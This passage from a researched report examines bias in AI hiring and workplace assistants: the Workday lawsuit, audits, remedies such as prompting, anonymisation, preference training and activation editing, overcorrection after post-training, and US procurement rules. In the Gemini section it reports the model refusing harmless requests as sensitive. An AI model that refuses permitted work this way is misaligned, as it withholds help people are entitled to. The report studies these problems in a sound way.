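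In July 2024 the court allowed the claim that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, because its software allegedly did part of their hiring. It rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, leaving the claim of disparate impact. In May 2025 it let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal standard for this step was low. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the court also allowed claims under California law in June 2026.

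Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates. In September 2026 the applicants asked to bring the race, sex, age and disability claims as a full class action. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age collective. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications and that employers make the decisions.

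Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined the age claim. The applicants' statements covered 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and people described the same rejection or silence from both. This weakens any attempt to infer bias from a rejection, but it doesn't show that the software is fair. The applicants cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers. That is about 13 applications for every offer, so most applications would have ended in rejection or silence even if the system were fair.

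Academic audits are the clearest counterexample to the claim about scandal. Researchers measured pay advice, responses to softened requests and hiring decisions without needing a leak or a victim. The press later covered some of these audits. Dobson wrote about the work on phrasing for a human resources magazine, and *Study finds AI gives men and women different salary negotiation advice* (Broderick, 2026) covered a study of pay advice. The coverage was not always precise. Dobson reports that all four models gave less sophisticated answers to softened requests each time, although Mistral's job applications hardly changed.

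Developers sometimes publish their own results as well. OpenAI's study of its users' chats reported harmful stereotypes in its own products, at low rates, without any scandal to force it. The routes differ in what they reveal and how long they take:

| Route | What it revealed | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Leak to the press (Amazon) | How one company's tool marked women down | About three years after the company noticed |
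| Lawsuit (*Mobley v. Workday*) | Who might be liable and who holds the data, but no measured difference | Nearly four years after filing, and still undecided |
| Academic audits | The size and direction of differences in named models | From months to about three years after a model's release |
| Developer's own study (OpenAI) | Rates of stereotyped answers in real chats | Within a year of the chats |

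The general claim is therefore false, but a narrower one is fairly convincing. Academic audits mostly test a model with prompts that researchers wrote. They seldom include a particular employer's instructions, job criteria and stored data, which can create or remove a bias. The public has depended largely on leaks and lawsuits to learn how the tools at specific companies behave. Scandals also tend to involve faults that people can recognise at a glance, such as the pictures from Google's image generator in 2024, rather than a salary suggestion that is 2% too low.

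Outside researchers have also had legal worries. Dastin reported in 2018 that the American Civil Liberties Union was challenging a law that allowed the prosecution of people who tested hiring websites for discrimination. A federal court decided in 2020 that the research in that case would not be a crime. But outside researchers still cannot test settings that only the employer can see. The employer can test them itself. To detect a three-point difference, it would need about 1,130 invented applications in two versions each, or 2,260 answers from a tool it already has.

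## Ways of removing the difference and how well they work

Employees can change only what they type and what an assistant remembers about them. An employer can also write the assistant's standing instructions, decide which parts of an application it receives and choose the model. Retraining a model or editing its internal state requires access to its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers have that access, and so does an employer that runs an open model itself.

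### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest correction is to add an instruction to the prompt, and in 2023 this seemed almost enough. Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, and found that bias fell sharply when the prompt stressed that race, gender and age must not influence the decision. Karvonen and Marks cite another study from that year with the same result on real résumés. But when they made the prompts in their own hiring audit more realistic, gaps of up to 12 points appeared despite such instructions.

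An instruction can even make bias worse. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested two small models on invented applications for jobs and university places, comparing their decisions on the same qualifications under white, Black, Asian and Latino names. The bias score is the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions, averaged over all applications and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if the name never changes the decision and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two.

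Gemma 2B had a hiring score of 8.55. Telling it not to discriminate by race, gender or religion raised the score to 20.34, an increase of 137%. When the instruction also said that discrimination is illegal and unethical, the score was 20.63, or 141% above the original. If every split was two against two, names changed the outcome for about 17% of applications originally and about 41% after either instruction.

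Four other instructions reduced Gemma's score to zero, but only because Gemma then rejected everyone. Llama 3.2 3B's hiring score fell from 26.79 to below 2 because it accepted nearly everyone. A tester who looked only at the gap between groups would have counted both results as successes.

Larger models are less erratic, but an instruction may have little effect on them. In their Japanese hiring test, Hoffstedde and colleagues told five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely. Women's advantage fell from 0.162 to 0.137 points on a ten-point scale, a change that could easily be due to chance. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

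Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, compared several kinds of instruction. Their models read sentences that mention two occupations, such as "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she was late", and chose which person the pronoun referred to. The researchers measured how much more often a model picked each occupation for "he" than for "she", or the reverse, and averaged the differences over 40 occupations. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B:

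| Instruction | Average bias, in points | Correct answers when the sentence was clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 94.9% |
| Avoid bias | 25.8 | 94.2% |
| Explain possible stereotypes, then answer | 29.0 | 94.0% |
| Answer with neutral placeholders first, then with the real words | 5.7 | 90.3% |
| Assume that most people in each job are of the less typical gender | 9.3 | 96.0% |

The last two methods look promising, although the final one also tended to reverse the model's biases. No method worked consistently across models. With the placeholders, the pattern of bias in Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B still closely matched the pattern before any prompting, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. These correlations don't measure the size of the biases, which could have shrunk while keeping the same pattern.

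Asking a model to explain its decisions doesn't reliably reduce the difference either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had 18 models assess résumés with and without a short explanation before each decision. In direct comparisons, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was 6.5 points without explanations and 7.2 with them. Some models improved and others got worse, with no significant overall trend.

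Adding an instruction takes so little effort that an employer may as well try it, provided the employer then repeats the paired test and checks how many people the model accepts. These experiments all involve applicants or pronouns, so we can't tell from them whether "ignore my gender" would remove a gap in pay advice. An employee who doesn't need advice specific to women or men can more easily leave their gender out of the prompt.

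### Removing names and other cues

Hiding candidates' names prevents a model from responding to them. Hoffstedde and colleagues used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a program that detects personal details, to replace every candidate's name with a placeholder. In the four models they could analyse, this removed nearly all of women's advantage. That was almost inevitable, because the man's and woman's versions of each prompt were then identical. Real men's and women's résumés differ in more than the name, so the method may work less well on them.

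The filter caught every name, but GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, apparently because of its safety rules. A neutral label such as "Candidate 14" might avoid this, but an employer would have to check.

Tan and colleagues tested what a model can still infer once the name is gone. They had a model write 100 résumés for real job adverts in Singapore. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men and women from four ethnic groups. The table shows how well Gemini 3 Flash identified each candidate's group, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

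| Details in the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | About 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | About 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | About 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Languages alone revealed ethnicity, while several weaker hints revealed gender. The models generally ranked Chinese and white men highest and Malay and Indian women lowest. The details added to the résumés were deliberately stereotyped, such as baking for women and building computers for men, so most real résumés would give weaker hints. Some of these details could also be relevant to the job. For example, membership of a robotics club may suggest technical interest. But when the résumés differed only in the stated languages, all four models tested chose the version associated with Chinese candidates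 most often, even though no advert required a particular language.

An employer can delete an applicant's name, hobbies and any languages the job doesn't require. Career history is harder to remove. A women's college, a long career break or the alumni network of a historically Black university may suggest an applicant's gender or race, but deleting every such detail would also remove much of the evidence that the applicant can do the job.

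### Rewriting requests in a neutral style

When the cue is phrasing, removing it means rewriting the request, which Van Koevering and Field suggest users could have a model do before it answers. This may help, since direct requests in their study received more formal documents than softened ones, but they did not test rewriting.

Rewriting requests also makes the assistant generate more text. If an employee writes a 50-word request for a 200-word email, an assistant that rewrites the request first has to generate 250 words instead of 200, or 25% more. Van Koevering and Field object that this effectively penalizes writing habits more common among women. Employees could learn to write more directly, but that puts the burden on them, and a blunt style may not suit them or their workplace.

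A developer could rewrite every request automatically, so that employees wouldn't have to do it themselves. Van Koevering and Field worry that this would be paternalistic, because some people choose a gentle tone and want the email to keep it. A rewrite can also change the task, as a few rewrites in their experiment seem to have done. It also can't restore a detail that someone writing in a second language left out.

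### Training with balanced examples and preferences

Developers can also train a model to respond less to a cue, either with balanced examples of the answers it should give to everyone or with preference pairs, each made up of a better and a worse answer. A common way to learn from such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

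loss = −log σ(β × [log(*P*(better) ÷ *P*₀(better)) − log(*P*(worse) ÷ *P*₀(worse))])

*P* is the probability that the model now gives a particular answer, and *P*₀ is the probability before training. The function σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a change in the probabilities affects the loss. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.626.

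The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the worse answer's likelihood falls more.

This may help explain a result in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025). Llama 3.1 8B had to complete sentences such as "The nurse was" using at least one word for assertiveness, such as "confident", and one for warmth, such as "caring". It did so 99.9% of the time after training on 750 balanced examples, but only about 4.5% of the time after training on 750 preference pairs, when two-thirds of its sentences contained neither kind of word. Each type of training took three to four hours on one graphics processor.

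One narrow task is weak support for Mahesh's general conclusion that preference learning cannot teach a model to combine qualities in this way. The balanced examples came from 18 sentence templates that always included both kinds of word, so the model may have learned little more than that pattern. Calling a nurse confident and caring is also very different from giving fair career advice. Preference pairs have worked much better when the model only had to choose an answer.

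For differences caused by phrasing, Van Koevering and Field would prefer developers to train models to write for a document's readers instead of matching the style of the request. For instance, a developer could train a model to write the same good letter whether the request is softened or direct. The researchers think models could learn this because politeness already seems to depend on the type of document. This is a proposal without test results.

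### When training on gender harms other traits

Training that improves how a model treats one trait can worsen how it treats another, which researchers call bias spillover. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) tested for it with BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about traits such as age, disability and religion. In one question, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model must say who is a good preschool teacher. With no other information, the correct answer is "Not answerable". In another version, the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews, so he is the correct answer.

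The researchers turned 3,847 of the gender questions into 7,694 preference pairs and trained three open models on them with DPO. On gender questions kept out of the training, accuracy rose by 20.7 points in Mistral 7B, 15.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.4 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Average accuracy also rose for every other trait, which suggests that training on gender helped everyone. For physical appearance, however, separating the two kinds of question changes the picture:

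| Model | All appearance questions | Enough information to answer | Too little information to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +6.5 points | +25.1 points | −11.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 points | +20.3 points | −14.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.2 points | +8.8 points | −2.4 points |

The models answered more accurately when the facts were clear, and this gain outweighed a loss in accuracy on questions with too little information. Llama's accuracy on questions with too little information also fell significantly for sexual orientation (5.6 points) and disability (4.0 points).

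These figures measure accuracy, so they show that the models guessed more often when they had too little information, but not whom the guesses disadvantaged. Training and testing also used questions from the same benchmark, so part of the improvement may come from learning its format. The loss of accuracy still matters at work because managers often ask about people when there is little evidence. A developer that corrects a gender gap should retest other traits and test clear and unclear cases separately.

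### Editing the model's internal state

As a model processes text, each layer represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Karvonen and Marks changed these numbers while the model was running, without retraining it. For gender, the method has four steps at each layer:

1. **Find the group means.** Run the model on texts about men and texts about women, then average the activations for each group. Call the averages *r*₁ and *r*₂.
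2. **Find the direction that separates them.** Calculate *d* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) ÷ (*s* + 0.0001), where *s* is the standard deviation of each number in the activations. Dividing by *s* stops the most variable numbers from dominating. Then rescale *d* to length 1 and call it *u*.
3. **Find the midpoint.** Calculate *b* = ½ × (*r*₁ · *u* + *r*₂ · *u*). The product *r* · *u* gives the position of *r* along the direction.
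4. **Shift each new activation to the midpoint.** Replace *v* with *v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) × *u*.

They calculated a similar shift for race and applied both at every layer and every position in the text.

This example uses activations of two numbers, though real ones contain thousands. Suppose *u* is (0.6, 0.8), the midpoint is 7 and an applicant's activation is (5, 10). Its position along *u* is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, which is 4 beyond the midpoint. Subtracting 4 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (2.6, 6.8), whose position is 7. The same calculation moves every applicant's position to 7, so the direction no longer distinguishes men from women. Information at right angles to it does not change.

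Karvonen and Marks calculated the directions from invented scenarios and then applied the edit to real résumés. It reduced gaps of up to 11 points to less than 2.5 points in every case, and typically to less than 1. It also worked when an alumni network suggested the applicant's race, a cue that remains after names are removed. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit had not closed the gaps by making the models accept or reject everyone.

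To measure the cost, the researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | Score before the edit | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 0.1 |

The largest loss is about one more wrong answer in every 27 questions. A cruder edit, which set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) warns that corrections for bias can damage unrelated abilities, and notes that activation editing is still less widely used than other methods.

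An edit can also stop working when the prompt changes. To find the part of Gemma 2B's internal state that represented race, Nguyen and Tan swapped parts of that state between two applicants and checked whether the decision changed as it would if the applicants had swapped names. Replacing the part they found with its average across races cut the bias score from 13.54 to 5.75 in admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 in hiring.

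The edit developed for admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But when the prompt gave the admissions details in a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the edit cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. Karvonen and Marks's method worked more consistently across prompts, perhaps because it was applied to every layer and they used larger models. However, they tested only information technology résumés in the realistic settings, and only Black and white, male and female candidates.

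### Why phrasing may be harder to edit

Van Koevering and Field could detect softened phrasing in a small Llama model almost perfectly, but they had less success editing it. They added the direction that separates softened from direct requests to the model's activations at layer 5. A moderate push towards softer language produced coherent text full of hedges, but an equally strong push towards direct language produced formatting errors and stray place names. Doubling the push in either direction reduced the output to repeated words.

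The researchers conclude that phrasing is entangled with other features the model needs to write coherently. This is plausible because a model needs a request's wording to answer it, whereas it can assess a résumé without using the candidate's gender. "Could you possibly" may carry information about tone, grammar and what the user wants. The signal also appears early. Replacing activations from a softened request with those from the direct version changed the output most when the researchers did it in the first few layers, and an error introduced there passes through all the later layers.

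Van Koevering and Field's experiment does not rule out a successful edit. They pushed every activation by a fixed amount, whereas Karvonen and Marks moved each one only as far as a midpoint. This gentler method might work for phrasing too, especially in a larger model.

### Comparing the methods

An employer that rents a commercial assistant usually can't edit its activations, but it can switch to another model. Switching can matter a lot, since the largest pay gap Born and colleagues measured was about ten times the smallest. Tan and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its family reliably predicted how evenly it treated candidates, so the employer would have to test each option.

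| Method | Who can apply it | Best measured effect | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Anyone | Pronoun bias fell from 27.8 to 5.7 points in one model | Almost nothing, though the best method lowered accuracy by about 5 points | It has no effect, increases bias or leads the model to accept or reject everyone |
| Removing names | Employees and employers | Nearly all of women's advantage disappeared | A filter, and possible refusals | Languages, hobbies and career history still reveal the group |
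| Rewriting requests | Anyone | Not tested as a remedy | More text to generate, and perhaps a lost tone | The rewrite changes the task |
| Balanced examples | Developers, or employers with an open model | 99.9% success on one sentence task | About three hours of training for a small model | The model learns a template |
| Preference pairs | Developers, or employers with an open model | Accuracy on gender questions rose by 4 to 21 points | Preference data and training | Treatment of another trait gets worse |
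| Activation editing | Developers, or employers with an open model | Hiring gaps fell below 2.5 points | 0.1 to 3.7 points on a general test | A new prompt format or an entangled cue breaks it |

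## How a correction can create the opposite bias

Overcorrection occurs when a change meant to remove a bias against one group leaves the model biased in that group's favour. Some researchers suspect that this has already happened, because recent models have often favoured women and Black candidates in hiring tests. Gadhia and colleagues cite JobFair, the 2024 hiring benchmark, as a sign that post-training can overcompensate. Bone and colleagues cite another 2024 study, in which Nghiem and others suggested that post-training explains why hiring biases are so inconsistent.

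### A test that counts only one kind of failure

Suppose a developer tests a model's interview decisions before releasing it. The test measures the interview rate for women minus the rate for equally qualified men, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The model fails if this measured difference is below zero and passes otherwise.

A model that treats men and women identically would fail this test half the time, because chance is as likely to put women slightly behind as slightly ahead. To pass 95% of the time, the model's true gap must be 1.645 standard errors above zero:

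1.645 × 2 ≈ 3.3 percentage points in women's favour

The test does not discourage a tilt of this size or larger. If the model has to pass ten independent tests, such as one for each of ten occupations, it needs a tilt of about 5.1 points to have a 95% chance of passing them all. Tests with larger samples weaken the incentive to tilt, because halving the standard error halves the tilt needed to pass.

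A tilt can also appear without anyone intending it. Suppose the developer trains many versions of the model and releases only those that pass. If the versions' true gaps average zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the released versions will favour women by about 1.1 points on average, because versions that favour women are more likely to pass.

The threshold matters too. If the model failed only when women were behind by more than 3.3 points, a neutral model would pass 95% of the time, and the developer would have no reason to make it favor women. But the test would still not catch any existing bias against men.

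Raters can create the same incentive during post-training. Suppose a rater gives 1 point for a correct interview decision and none for a wrong one, but takes off 0.1 points on average when the model rejects a woman, because some of those rejections look sexist. Let *p* be the probability that a candidate is suitable:

| Decision | Expected score for a man | Expected score for a woman |
|---|---|---|
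| Invite | *p* | *p* |
| Reject | 1 − *p* | 0.9 − *p* |

The model scores best by inviting men when *p* is above 0.5 and women when it is above 0.45. Gender doesn't change the decision for strong or weak candidates, but a woman with a 47% chance of being suitable gets an interview and a man with the same chance does not.

This explanation is plausible, but no published experiment appears to test it directly. Researchers could train two copies of one base model, one with raters who penalise unfair treatment of either sex and the other with raters who penalise only unfair treatment of women. Until then, the evidence comes from comparing models before and after post-training, which can show when a bias appeared but not what the raters rewarded.

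### Lessons that spread and corrections in the wrong place

A developer might train a model on stories with more female surgeons so that it stops making every surgeon in its stories a man. The model might learn to vary the gender of fictional characters, or it might learn something broader, such as to prefer a woman whenever a request involves a job. The training stories fit both lessons, so they don't determine which one the model learns. The broader lesson does little harm in fiction, but in a hiring decision it could keep a man from getting an interview.

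A correction can also create a bias where there was none. If a model already invites equally qualified men and women to interview at the same rate, a push in women's favour can only make its decisions less equal. This is a risk because developers apply much of their training to every kind of request, while biases differ between tasks. A model that suggests lower pay for women but prefers them for interviews needs opposite corrections for the two tasks. A general push in women's favour might narrow the pay gap but widen the interview gap.

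### Gemini's image generator

The best-known public case of overcorrection involved a feature for creating images of people, which Google added to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned the feature to show "a range of people", because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. Someone who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" was supposed to get exactly that. Raghavan did not publish the wording of any instruction.

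Gemini also varied people's ethnicity where doing so was historically inaccurate. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the feature appeared to refuse requests for images of white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that the images often downplayed or ignored white people.

Raghavan blamed two faults. The tuning had failed to account for requests that clearly should not produce a range of people, which led the model to "overcompensate". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests as sensitive. Google switched off images of people on 22 February, about three weeks after the launch, and promised extensive testing before restoring them. It began restoring them in August 2024 with a newer image model.

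The Viking images are a clear example of a correction applied in the wrong place. Some variety is reasonable when a user asks for a footballer, because the request leaves ethnicity open, but a request for a German soldier in 1943 largely determines it. A tester who measured only the variety of faces would have counted the soldier images as a success.

But the case is weak evidence about hiring. Raghavan described the Gemini app as separate from Google's underlying models, and there is no evidence that its image settings affected decisions about people. The fault was also visible in a single picture, whereas a small bias in interview decisions would not be visible in a single decision.

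### What changed at each stage of OLMo 3

OLMo 3 is useful here because two studies tested it after each stage of post-training. Gadhia and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version for their stories about workers, and Bone and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter version on hiring. Together, their results give some idea of whether a habit in stories carries over to decisions:

| Stage | Odds that a story is about a woman, compared with the base model | Women's advantage in hiring |
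|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 2.6 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 2.6 points |
| Preference optimisation | 2.77 | 2.3 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.4 points |

Between the two versions of OLMo, the odds of a female character roughly tripled, but women's advantage in hiring barely changed. If a learned tendency to choose female characters had spread to hiring, that advantage should have grown. The comparison is imperfect because the versions differ in size and the larger one had slightly newer post-training. It is still the most direct evidence available on whether the tendency spreads, and it suggests that in OLMo it did not.

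The stories don't show overcorrection in the strict sense either, because women were not scarce in them before post-training. Gadhia and colleagues compared the base model's stories with US employment figures for 84 occupations, and in nearly all of them the stories had a higher share of women than the real workforce. In the 15 occupations they studied in detail, post-training widened this difference in all but the most male-dominated jobs. This looks more like an unnecessary adjustment in women's favour, if anyone intended one at all. Gadhia and colleagues do not regard employment figures as a target for the stories.

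Female words slightly outnumbered male words in the fine-tuning data, with odds of about 1.08. The odds after fine-tuning were much higher, at 2.31, so the model did more than copy the proportions in its examples. But a word count can miss patterns, such as female names that appear mainly in stories.

One-sided raters probably did not cause the last increase, from 2.77 to 3.14. Gadhia and colleagues describe that stage as training on tasks whose answers software can check, which leaves little opportunity to penalise a story about a man.

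When the prompt stated the worker's gender, post-training had more mixed effects. It made the stories less positive about both men and women, though less so for women. It also made stories about men more varied than the base model's, but did not do the same for stories about women.

### Ten models before and after post-training

One model family cannot settle the question, so the table below covers all ten open models that Bone and colleagues tested. The figures are differences in percentage points, where a positive number means that the model chose Black applicants more often than white ones, or women more often than men:

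| Model | Black applicants, before | Black applicants, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Falcon H1 | 0 | 0 | +6 | +5 |
| Gemma 3 | −7 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| GLM 4 | +4 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Granite 4 | −6 | +1 | 0 | +4 |
| Ministral 3 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Moonlight | 0 | +5 | +1 | +1 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | +1 | 0 | +3 | +10 |
| OLMo 3 | +2 | 0 | +3 | +2 |
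| Qwen 3.5 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |

None of the base models favoured men, so post-training had no bias against women to overcorrect. Seven of the ten already favoured women significantly, and eight did after post-training. The average advantage rose from 2.0 to 3.1 points, so about two-thirds of the final advantage existed before post-training. Much of the increase came from Nemotron; without it, the average rise falls from 1.1 points to 0.5 but remains statistically significant.

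Women gained several points in Granite and Nemotron, although neither model had disadvantaged them, which fits the idea of a misplaced correction. Ernie is a counterexample, because post-training entirely removed its preference for women.

Three base models disadvantaged Black applicants, and none did so after post-training. Gemma's gap shrank from −7.1 points to −0.2, while Granite and Qwen ended with a preference for Black applicants of only about one point. Moonlight had no clear racial bias at first and ended with a five-point preference for Black applicants. In four other models, a preference for Black applicants shrank or disappeared. The average shift across models was 1.5 points towards Black applicants, but it is close to zero without Gemma and Granite.

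Overcorrection is easier to see in comparisons that combine race and gender. Among younger applicants, the base version of Granite chose Black women about 7 points less often than white men, and the later version chose them about 5 points more often. Gemma's selection rate for Black women went from about 6 points below the rate for white men to 5 points above it. But both later models also favoured white women over white men by 4 or 5 points, so they seem to favour women in general.

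The results for age are the best evidence against a general push towards legally protected groups. Older applicants lost ground in eight of the ten models, the most consistent change that Bone and colleagues found. If developers' raters or rules had rewarded any decision in favour of a protected group, older applicants should have gained too. Raters may have been alert to race and gender without thinking about age, but the results don't show whether they were.

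### Stereotypes that survive post-training

Yahia and colleagues tested whether post-training changed models' underlying associations, rather than their decisions. On their sentence tests, a score above 50% means that a model favors stereotypes over their opposites, and a score below 50% means the reverse. If post-training had overcorrected these associations, we would expect scores below 50%. Instead, overall scores stayed fairly level during post-training.

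In a closer analysis of three small models, the changes after post-training were modest. The preference for stereotypes about occupations grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The preference for racial stereotypes shrank slightly in all three.

Yahia and colleagues also tested whether post-training had changed how the models represent these stereotypes. They added noise to the word that names a group, such as "Italy", which disrupted the model's preference. They then restored parts of the model's internal state to see which brought the preference back. Parts taken from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as its own parts did, and vice versa. The stereotypes therefore seem to have survived post-training largely intact.

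A model can still associate women with nursing while favouring women in interviews, so these results don't rule out overcorrection in decisions. They suggest that any overcorrection is learned in addition to the old stereotypes and doesn't reverse them. The models in this part of the study had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Explanations that don't involve a correction

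Raw training text is the best-supported alternative explanation for the gender bias, because most of the ten base models already favoured women. Nobody has traced that preference to particular documents. The text may include many statements that welcome female applicants, or the names in the test may have other associations that happen to favour the women.

Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a small model that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On one benchmark, overall stereotype scores varied by 3.9 points, but scores for physical appearance varied by 19.4. A bias of several points on one trait can therefore arise by chance, although some of this variation may be due to the small number of questions about appearance.

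The wording of a job advert can produce a bias that looks like overcorrection. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's recruitment experiments, white candidates' disadvantage relative to Black candidates nearly disappeared when the adverts no longer welcomed underrepresented groups. A model that favours Black candidates after reading such a welcome may be following what looks like an instruction in the advert. In the gender experiment, the job titles changed along with the wording. The competitive adverts were for jobs such as "Senior Sales Strategist" and the cooperative ones for jobs such as "Patient Care Coordinator", so the models may have reacted to the type of job. Standing instructions could have a similar effect. Every prompt Karvonen and Marks used included an instruction not to discriminate, and each bias they found favoured Black or female candidates.

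The design of a test can also affect the apparent bias. Arcuschin and colleagues signalled gender through pronouns, first names and, in some versions of a résumé, phrases such as "male Director". Few real applicants would write that, and a model might respond to the unusual emphasis on gender. About a third of the biases they detected had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, so some may be weaker than the headline figures.

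None of these explanations accounts for everything. Nemotron's preference for women tripled after post-training, which raw text cannot explain. Prompt wording cannot explain it either, because Bone and colleagues used the same hiring prompts before and after post-training. Something in post-training caused the change, but not necessarily a deliberate correction. The model also became much better at choosing by qualifications, so its preference for women may have grown as a side effect of learning to make more decisive choices.

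### Whether favouring disadvantaged groups is a remedy

Some people would accept a tilt towards women or Black applicants because human employers still discriminate, and a small advantage in one place might offset a disadvantage elsewhere. Bone and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which US employers contacted Black applicants about 2.1 percentage points less often than white ones. If an assistant screens applications before a biased manager sees them, a two-point tilt could bring the final result closer to equal.

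Another argument, based on merit, is that a woman's record may understate her ability if she had to overcome more obstacles than a man with the same record. An assistant that treated the two records as equal would then undervalue her.

The first argument is weaker if the assistant replaces the biased manager, because there may be no human bias left to offset. The tilt would then put white applicants at a new disadvantage. Discrimination in the field experiment also varied greatly between employers, so a fixed tilt would do too little at the worst employers and create unfairness at those that already treated applicants equally.

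The argument from merit relies on a group average, but an assistant cannot tell from a name whether a particular woman faced obstacles. It could instead give applicants of any gender credit for the obstacles they describe.

A deliberate remedy would also need a stated purpose, a chosen size and a way to tell when it is no longer needed. The biases in these models have none of the three. They range from zero to ten points, change with the prompt and usually don't appear in the model's reasoning. US employers would face a legal problem too, because Title VII protects individuals, including men and white applicants. The case for a remedy is much stronger in fiction, where a developer can decide to show more female engineers without taking a job from anyone.

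### The US order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on AI models that the federal government buys. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort a model's output. The order cites an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings, in its images. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's summary, also titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), says the order associates DEI with ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and with discrimination by race or sex.

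The order sets out two principles for large language models. "Truth-seeking" requires them to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

In December 2025, Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which explains how agencies should apply these principles. Every new contract for a language model must include terms on both principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies and give staff a way to report violations. They should make a vendor's refusal to correct a violation grounds for ending the contract. The rules expire after two years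 unless the budget office extends them.

Vendors must always supply basic documents, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and test results. An agency may also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to comply with the rules of another government. A vendor that had adjusted a model to satisfy the EU or a US state might therefore have to disclose the change. Hickok (2026) criticises the policy because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny.

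Agencies spent 2026 turning the policy into contract terms:

- **May:** The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) put Vought's rules into practice for the department's own purchases.
- **August:** Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for many agencies. Their objections covered the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI, as reported by Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.
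- **October:** The GSA issued the clause for new contracts before completing the formal rulemaking process, and included some of the changes that commenters had suggested, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It took effect on 19 October, as reported by Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. The Pentagon sent its own guidance on the two principles to its purchasing officials, as described by Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

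The order covers what the government buys and does not govern which assistants private employers use. It could still affect them, because a developer may find it cheaper to sell everyone the same model than to maintain a separate version for the government.

### Neutrality or another tilt

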